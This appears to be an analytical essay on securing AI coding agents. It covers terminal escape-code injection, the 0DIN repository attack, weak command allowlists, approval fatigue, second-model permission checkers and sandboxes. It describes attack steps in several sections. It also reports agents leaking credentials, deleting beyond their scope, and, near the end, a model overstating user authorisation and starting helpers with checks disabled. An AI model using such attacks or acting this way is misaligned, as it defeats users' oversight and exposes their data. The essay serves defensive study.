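The fish shell suggests the rest of a half-typed command in grey. According to fish shell's *Interactive use*, the suggestions come from earlier commands, completions and valid file paths, and they do not run unless the user accepts them. Pressing the right arrow key copies the grey text onto the command line, and the user must then press Enter to run it. Warp's *Autosuggestions* describes much the same behavior in another terminal program.

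Users can give up this protection. *Fish-like autosuggestions for zsh*, the documentation of a plugin for another shell, lists a function that accepts a suggestion and runs it immediately. The user must first assign the function to a key, and pressing that key is still a decision to run the text on the screen.

Shell suggestions can include text from a model. If someone pastes an install command from a chatbot, the shell may suggest it again weeks later, when it looks familiar. Fish marks nonexistent commands in red, but it doesn't mark an invented package name that follows a real package manager's command.

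Completion scripts can run code before the user presses Enter. When someone presses Tab in Bash, a widely used GNU shell, Bash looks for completion rules for the command on the line. The rules may contain a fixed list of words or name a function or program for Bash to run. GNU's *Programmable Completion Builtins* states that such a function runs in the current shell, so it can change settings in the user's session. Most scripts do something modest, such as the Fish shell's script for the build tool make, which offers the names of the tasks in the project's build file.

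A model's text matters here only if it ends up in a completion script or in a program the script runs. Completion scripts are ordinary files, so an agent could write one, but fish keeps the user's own scripts in a personal settings folder outside the project. By default, Codex can't write there, and in manual mode Claude Code asks the user before its file tools write there. Anthropic warns that a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user can.

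There appears to be no publicly known incident in which autocompletion alone ran text that a model had written. The lack of reports is only modest evidence that this doesn't happen, because someone who accepts a bad suggestion and presses Enter will probably regard it as their own mistake. But such an incident is also unlikely because the shell does nothing with the grey suggested text until the user accepts it.

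### Text that a terminal obeys

A terminal displays most of the characters it receives and interprets the rest as instructions, which can change the colour of text, move the cursor or clear the screen. Many of these control characters belong to longer escape sequences that begin with a special character. The technical site dgl.cx traces these sequences to an old standard for displays and printers. Because the instructions arrive in the same stream as the text, terminals have the same difficulty as language models in separating commands from content. MITRE notes that the effects range from coloured text to fake prompts.

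In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested what happens when these characters come from a model. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* credits Leon Derczynski with discovering that models can write them. Rehberger built a small program that sent a file or web page to a model and printed the answer in the terminal. When the page contained hostile instructions, the model's summary included characters that moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the computer beep.

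Other tests had more serious results:

- The answer could put text on the user's clipboard. Most of the terminals removed the final line break when the user pasted it, so a planted command would still wait for Enter, but some did not.
- The answer could contain a clickable link with private data in its address. The terminal in VS Code asked for confirmation before opening it.
- Apple's Terminal program could look up an internet name as soon as it displayed certain characters. The name could include anything in the model's input, so data could leave without a click, as it does when a chat window loads an image.

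Rehberger wrote the program for the test, and some attacks took several tries. The results therefore show what a careless program would permit, not how often popular products are vulnerable. Displaying a hostile log file can have the same effects, so the risk also exists without a model.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (April 2025) examined text going in the other direction, from an outside tool to a model. Claude Code 0.2.76 passed the descriptions and results of MCP tools to the terminal without filtering them, so an attacker who controlled a tool could hide text from the user that the model would still read. In one demonstration, the hidden text was a claim that the user's software had to come from a particular server, and Claude then recommended downloading packages from there.

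That demonstration used white text, which is invisible only on a white background. Moving the cursor and writing over the earlier text hides it on any background. In one of the security company's examples, a reassuring report from an invented code scan overwrote the hostile instruction, so a user who carefully read everything on the screen would have found nothing wrong.

Control characters can also interfere with an approval request. *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw in which such characters in a tool's description could alter the prompt that asks the user to authorise a command. The user might then approve something different from what the screen showed. *CVE-2026-47090* (releasealert.dev) describes a related flaw, since fixed by the developers, in Claude HUD, a plugin that displays Claude Code's activity. There, the characters could come from a folder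 name or a code branch's address, so no model had to write them.

It is unclear whether Claude Code itself now filters tool results. Anthropic's list of safeguards against prompt injection does not mention control characters, but the version that Trail of Bits tested is very old. Terminals also still have flaws of their own. In 2026 the security firm Calif described a flaw in iTerm2, a Mac terminal program, that let displayed text imitate the messages one of the program's features exchanges with a remote machine.

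The remedy is simpler than most defences against prompt injection. Trail of Bits suggests replacing every escape character with a harmless placeholder before the text reaches the terminal. Rehberger's version prints control characters as visible symbols. Replacing all control characters is safer than replacing only escape characters, because one of Rehberger's tests hid text with backspaces, which are not escape sequences. Either approach removes colours and links from tool results, but the agent's software can add its own formatting afterwards.

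### Commands that never reach the keyboard

When an agent proposes a command, its software runs the command, refuses it or prompts the user for approval. Current tools differ in how they select among these actions, according to documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (*Agent approvals & security*) and Cursor.

| Tool and setting | What can run without asking the user | What needs the user's approval |
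|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that the program allows outright or a second model judges safe | Some remaining actions |
| Claude Code, manual mode | A built-in set of commands that only read, and anything the user has already allowed | Other commands |
| Codex, recommended setting for version-controlled folders | Commands in the project folder, inside a sandbox without network access | Edits outside the folder and commands that need the network |
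| Cursor, default setting | Reading and searching files, and most edits | Terminal commands |

Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code in the terminal and in VS Code, so many users won't be asked to approve most commands unless they change the setting.

Even in manual mode, one keypress can create a lasting permission. For example, a request to run a project's tests includes an option not to ask again for commands that begin the same way. If the user chooses it, Claude Code saves a rule that applies in every later session in that repository. When the user approves several linked commands together, Claude Code may save up to five rules. Anthropic says the program offers this option only when the request can show everything the rule would allow. The user sees the exact wording of the rule, but can't see what code those commands will run in later sessions.

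### A repository with no malicious code

A command can also do more than its wording suggests on the first day. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a demonstration for 0DIN. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* identifies 0DIN as Mozilla's platform for rewarding people who report flaws in generative AI. The demonstration went as follows:

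1. A developer asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running.
2. Claude read the setup notes and installed the packages the project required.
3. The application stopped with an error message saying that the user had to initialise it first. The message named the command for doing so.
4. Claude ran that command as an ordinary repair.
5. The command started a setup script, which fetched text from a source outside the repository and ran it as a command.
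6. The attacker controlled that text and gained a shell on the developer's machine, with the developer's own rights.

The developer's terminal showed two ordinary lines about starting the platform. The attacker could now read any passwords and access keys in the session and install something to regain access later.

Checking the visible command would have revealed only a request to initialise the project. Predicting the result would have required finding the script behind the command, recognising that it ran text from elsewhere, and obtaining that text. The attacker could also change the text at any time without touching the repository, so one harmless run would not show that the next would be safe.

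A careful reviewer might have caught the attack, although Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner or human reviewer ever would have. The repository didn't contain the harmful command, but it did contain the script that fetched and ran it. Careful reviewers treat a script that runs downloaded text as a warning sign, whatever the text contains at the time.

Hall and Engelbrecht also call the attack indirect prompt injection, although the model did not have to obey a strange or hidden instruction. The error message was accurate, and a person following the same notes would probably have run the same command. Because the agent ran it, there was no pause in which that person might have opened the script. The case is a demonstration with no known victims, and they do not report how many attempts they made or which permission mode they used. It is good evidence that the sequence can work, but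 it can't show how often it would.

They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including its scripts and anything the scripts fetch. An agent's software can display a script fairly easily. Showing fetched text is less reliable, because the text may change between the check and the run. Codex's sandbox would have blocked the fetch if network access was off, but the project also had to download its packages, so a user might well have turned network access on.

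### Why a list of permitted commands is weak

An allowlist checks a command's wording, but what the command does depends on the folder it runs in, the files it loads and its environment variables. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's files specify. An agent that is allowed to edit those files and has standing permission to run `npm test` can change what the command does without changing its wording.

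Two harmless commands can also be dangerous when combined. In manual mode, Claude Code can move to another folder inside the project without asking, and it can also read a project's history without asking, using Git, the standard program for tracking code changes. It does ask before running a single command that does both, because Git can run hook scripts it finds in the new folder.

Anthropic's documentation lists many other exceptions. A program for finding files can also delete them, and one that lists running processes can reveal environment variables. On Windows, a command that only mentions a network location can send the user's login details to another machine. Claude Code asks before running the risky forms of these commands. It also asks before running any command longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis can't handle commands that long. These precautions are sensible,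 but they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Published flaws show how easily developers overlook ways for commands to run without approval. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes commands that could run without approval and leak private data, a problem that Anthropic fixed in June 2025. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* records that, before version 2.3, Cursor's allowlist mode let certain built-in shell commands run without being on the list or needing approval. An attacker could therefore alter the environment that permitted commands relied on. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.220 to v2.1.221 Major Updates* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had closed two more gaps in its permission checks, one of them on Windows.

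A broad rule can defeat the list even when the software has no flaw. Some programs run other programs, for example by preparing a development environment and then starting a command inside it. A rule that permits one of these programs also permits whatever command follows its name, including a deletion. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness, because a rule may recognise a program in its usual form but miss it in another. Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails". *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for the code editor Zed, says permissions are of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script. All three companies offer or recommend limits that the operating system enforces however the model words a command.

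Command lists still give some protection against model error, because a model that makes a mistake usually writes the dangerous command in its ordinary form, which a rule is most likely to match. Users can reduce the risk by permitting exact commands instead of whole families of commands, and by requiring approval for changes to the files those commands run.

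## Where confirmation and sandboxing help

Some defences require less information about a piece of text than a list of permitted commands does, and some require none. Each defence in the preceding cases removes the actuator, limits what it can reach, delays it, or asks a person.

### What each defence has to know

Removing an actuator means stopping a program from acting on a certain type of text. For example, a chat window might not load remote images, or a triage agent might have no shell. Nobody has to judge whether the text is hostile, because the chat window displays every remote image address as plain text. But someone has to find every program that acts on the same text, and users lose the legitimate uses along with the dangerous ones.

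A limited actuator still runs, but with access to fewer files, network connections or credentials. Whoever sets the limits has to know what the task requires, but doesn't have to predict what the model will write. For example, a job that labels bug reports doesn't need a publishing token, whatever the reports contain. The limit must also apply to the right object. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) traces many published flaws in coding agents to checks that approved a name, such as a file path, that later pointed to a different file or program.

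A delay holds text back for a fixed time, or sends a new release to a small group of users first. The software only has to check how old the text or release is. The delay helps only if somebody discovers the problem in the meantime, which is likely for a popular package and very unlikely for a formula in a private workbook.

Asking for confirmation requires the most knowledge, because the person has to understand what the text will do on this machine at this moment and decide whether they want that. If a second model answers instead, it also has to work out what the person wants.

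### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, so they do object when a request contains something to judge.

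The same article reports an experiment that is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

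The testers weren't risking their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify a new default, so a careful programmer at work may do considerably better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest.

The decline fits older research on security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people paid less attention to browser warnings after repeated exposure, and others that found limited attention to and understanding of Android permission screens. The paper also reports on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time, which the researchers think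 is an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee said careful reading would defeat the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People seem to judge better when an approval request describes a consequence they recognise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The session was short and more than a third of the actions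 were excessive, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone on their hundredth routine request.

Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance. Its members received fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excess actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests people saw, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer requests alone make people careful.

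### Approval by a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to have a second model answer most requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the following process:

1. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, a fast check by the second model allows the action or flags it. Anthropic tuned this check to flag when in doubt.
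3. The model examines a flagged action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Text on a hostile page therefore can't reach the checker directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence whether a request is approved.

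OpenAI's version, Auto-review, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues published figures for it in April (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested both companies' checkers and the one in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

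| Checker and test | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex, synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
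| Codex, Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

The first three rows come from the companies themselves and mostly concern actions that look dangerous, such as leaking data or destroying work, while the actions in the last three rows look routine. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved. Nothing in the command was suspicious, and the user had never said to delete only their own files.

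Missing information of this kind explains most of the errors. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating which files, jobs or branches the agent was allowed to touch, the checkers approved 8–26% of those actions instead of 67–92%. They also blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents had that sentence from the start, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 repeated tasks. The researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so sentences written by ordinary users would probably have gaps. A stronger checking model did not reliably help. In Claude Code, the stronger model approved fewer bad actions only because it refused to give verdicts, which the program counts as blocks.

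Anthropic found much the same weakness in the earlier test. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

A tired person catches few of the dangerous commands that an automatic checker misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. The automatic checker is the better first check for actions that look dangerous. But the user knows things about who owns the files that the checker doesn't, and can supply that information most easily before the work starts.

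### What a request has to show

In the preceding cases, the confirmation requests that failed did not show the formula in Claude for Excel, the package's age and owner in npx, or the script behind the command in the 0DIN demonstration. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user complaints about other gaps, including a notification that omitted the command awaiting approval and a dialog that scrolled past the explanation.

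A useful confirmation request therefore shows the exact content, its destination and its effect. For the bakery's workbook, it would name the server outside the company that Excel is about to contact, show the part of the address that reads "forecast=48200", and warn that the figure can't be retrieved once it is sent. The agent's software has to build this request from the formula itself rather than from the model's description, which hidden instructions may have influenced.

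An approval should cover only what the person saw. In Commey's design, each approval applies to one operation on one identified file or program, has a time limit and works only once. If the file changes between the request and the action, the agent has to ask again.

The bearable number of requests is harder to establish. The 50 requests in Anthropic's experiment give a rough mark, since few testers caught anything beyond it. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 agent actions needed to leave the sandbox, and Auto-review passed only 3 of them to the user. A person who had to approve every crossing would reach 50 requests after about

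50 ÷ 0.072 ≈ 690 actions,

and with Auto-review after about

50 ÷ 0.0003 ≈ 167,000 actions.

Trębacz and colleagues point out that these ratios depend on the work and the settings. Even so, the sandbox spares the user the most questions, because it lets 9,280 of the 10,000 actions proceed without one.

Confirmation requests can also be longer if they are rare. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. An agent that asks only about such actions is asking about the ones people already examine more closely.

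### What file and network limits stop

Anthropic reports that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. The sandboxed agent can read files and write in the project folder, but has no network access by default.

By default, Codex starts in a sandbox that also confines the programs it launches, such as package managers and test runners, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code has instead started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Claude Code's own sandbox leaves its built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers running directly on the user's machine, as Anthropic notes in its documentation, whereas other arrangements enclose the whole program. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared.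 Anthropic chose this partly because Cowork's users can't be expected to judge shell commands.

File limits and network limits protect different things. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox design for coding agents on Macs, distinguishes the boundary with the host computer, which protects the machine, from the boundary with outside networks, which protects the data. File limits stop an agent from installing malware elsewhere on the computer or deleting documents outside the project. They don't stop it from ruining the project itself or sending out anything it can read. Network limits stop data from leaving and hostile programs from arriving, but they don't prevent mistaken deletions. Even with both in place, the company running the model still receives the user's prompts and the files the model reads.

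An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the network limit matters. A researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a routine request between colleagues. The employee gave it to Claude Code, which found cloud credentials on the machine and sent them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, a check for actions the user hadn't asked for could not catch the theft. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented it.

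An allowlist of network addresses can still let data out through a permitted address, as EchoLeak showed. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, and an outside researcher showed that this service would accept stolen files for an attacker's account. Anthropic now describes permitting an address as granting everything that address can do. Its fix checks which account a request uses as well as where the request is going.

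In July 2026 The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported research in which programs outside a sandbox trusted files that an agent had written inside it. A file from a sandbox therefore deserves no more trust than the agent that wrote it, and the limits have to cover the programs that later use it. Commey's prototype requires approval before an agent writes files that control other tools, and applies the same file rules to every program the agent starts. Against 74 test attacks, a list of permitted tools failed 66 times, and the same list with an ordinary command sandbox failed 56 times. The prototype failed twice and held another 14 attacks for a person to review. Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, which favours the prototype, but the ordinary sandbox's high failure rate is consistent with the July research.

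### The cases against the four defences

The table shows estimates of what each defence would have done on its own if it had worked as intended. "Limited" means the defence would have reduced the damage or would have worked only under certain conditions.

| Case | Removing the actuator | Limiting its reach | Delaying it | Asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMathChain | Stopped: no general interpreter receives the text | Limited: the code runs but finds little to steal or damage | Missed: the code does the same thing later | Missed: the person asking the question may be the attacker |
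| Invented package names | Limited: without install scripts, code still runs on import | Stopped: a list of approved packages excludes the name | Limited: the attacker can wait | Limited: the request must show the publisher and age |
| Unowned names in documentation | Limited: npx runs a package even without an install script | Limited: a package list doesn't cover scripts from web addresses | Limited: only the earliest installations fail | Missed: the command matches the official documentation |
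| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Missed: scanners exist to run new packages | Stopped: a closed network keeps the package off PyPI | Missed: scanners don't wait | Limited: staff who thought the test was closed might approve the upload |
| Cline | Stopped, if the triage agent was the way in: without a shell it installs nothing | Limited: separate caches and tokens protect releases but not the triage job | Stopped: users who wait a day skip version 2.3.0 | Missed: the stolen token bypassed the approval step |
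| Agents that edit settings | Stopped: project files can't start programs or waive approvals | Limited: a list of protected files may be incomplete | Missed: nobody else examines the edit | Limited: the request must come before the save |
| Spreadsheet formulas | Stopped: the formula contacts no server | Limited: only workbooks the assistant can read are exposed | Missed: the formula leaks data whenever it runs | Limited: the request must show the formula |
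| EchoLeak | Stopped: no remote image loads | Missed: a permitted Microsoft service forwarded the data | Missed: the image leaks data whenever it loads | Limited: the address looks like Microsoft's |
| 0DIN's setup command | Stopped, but an agent without a shell can't set up the project | Limited: the sandbox confines the intruder, but setup needs the network | Missed: the attacker can change the text at any time | Missed: the request shows an ordinary command |

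Removing the actuator stops six of the nine cases. In five of them the product would have lost a convenience or needed a narrower tool, but in the 0DIN case the user would have lost the agent's help with the task. Limits stop only two cases outright but help in all except one, so they are the best general protection when the actuator has to stay. Delay is useful almost only for published software.

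Asking a person to confirm does not reliably stop any of the nine cases. It works better against ordinary model errors, which the table hardly covers. For example, a user may well notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, because they recognize the folder's name and no attacker has disguised the command.

### Do gates make agents useless?

An agent that asks for confirmation at every step interrupts the work and pushes people towards settings with no protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed any command beginning with "python", a rule that permits almost anything.

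Requiring approval only for actions that would leave the sandbox disrupts work much less. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer refused 7 of 10,000 actions, and the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of those refusals. People can also supervise ordinary errands without stopping them. In Yan's study, 94.1% of the required actions were carried out when participants had to approve each one, and 96.9% when a model approved some of them.

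Strict confinement can interfere with legitimate work. Commey's prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations, with 8 approval requests, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. A programmer who relies daily on one of the three failed workflows would probably switch the protection off. Anthropic similarly complains that sandboxes need configuring for each new capability and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. These problems are a reason to loosen particular limits for particular tasks, such as opening the network to one package registry while an agent installs dependencies.

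### Do better models make gates unnecessary?

Models have become much harder to hijack. According to VentureBeat, an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) from February 2026 gave an injection success rate without safeguards of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% for one attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. Digital Applied (2026), quoting the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic reported further gains for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain.

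The most favourable result comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

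The true failure rate could be above zero even when there are zero successes. By a standard rule of thumb, when none of *n* independent trials fails, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. If all the attempts count as independent, that gives 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent, and counting each scenario only once gives 3/72, or about 4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

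A low success rate also matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anyone with a GitHub account could have opened a hundred issues on Cline's repository, and an attack that fails 99.9% of the time may still succeed through one of them.

Resistance to injection also doesn't help in several of the cases. Neither documentation that names an unowned package nor the error message in 0DIN's repository contains a hostile instruction for a model to resist. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the request came from the user. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models, similarly reports that resistance to injection had improved, but that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks by overstating what the user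 had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with the checks turned off. An agent's software can prevent this by keeping the setting that controls the checks where the agent can't change it.
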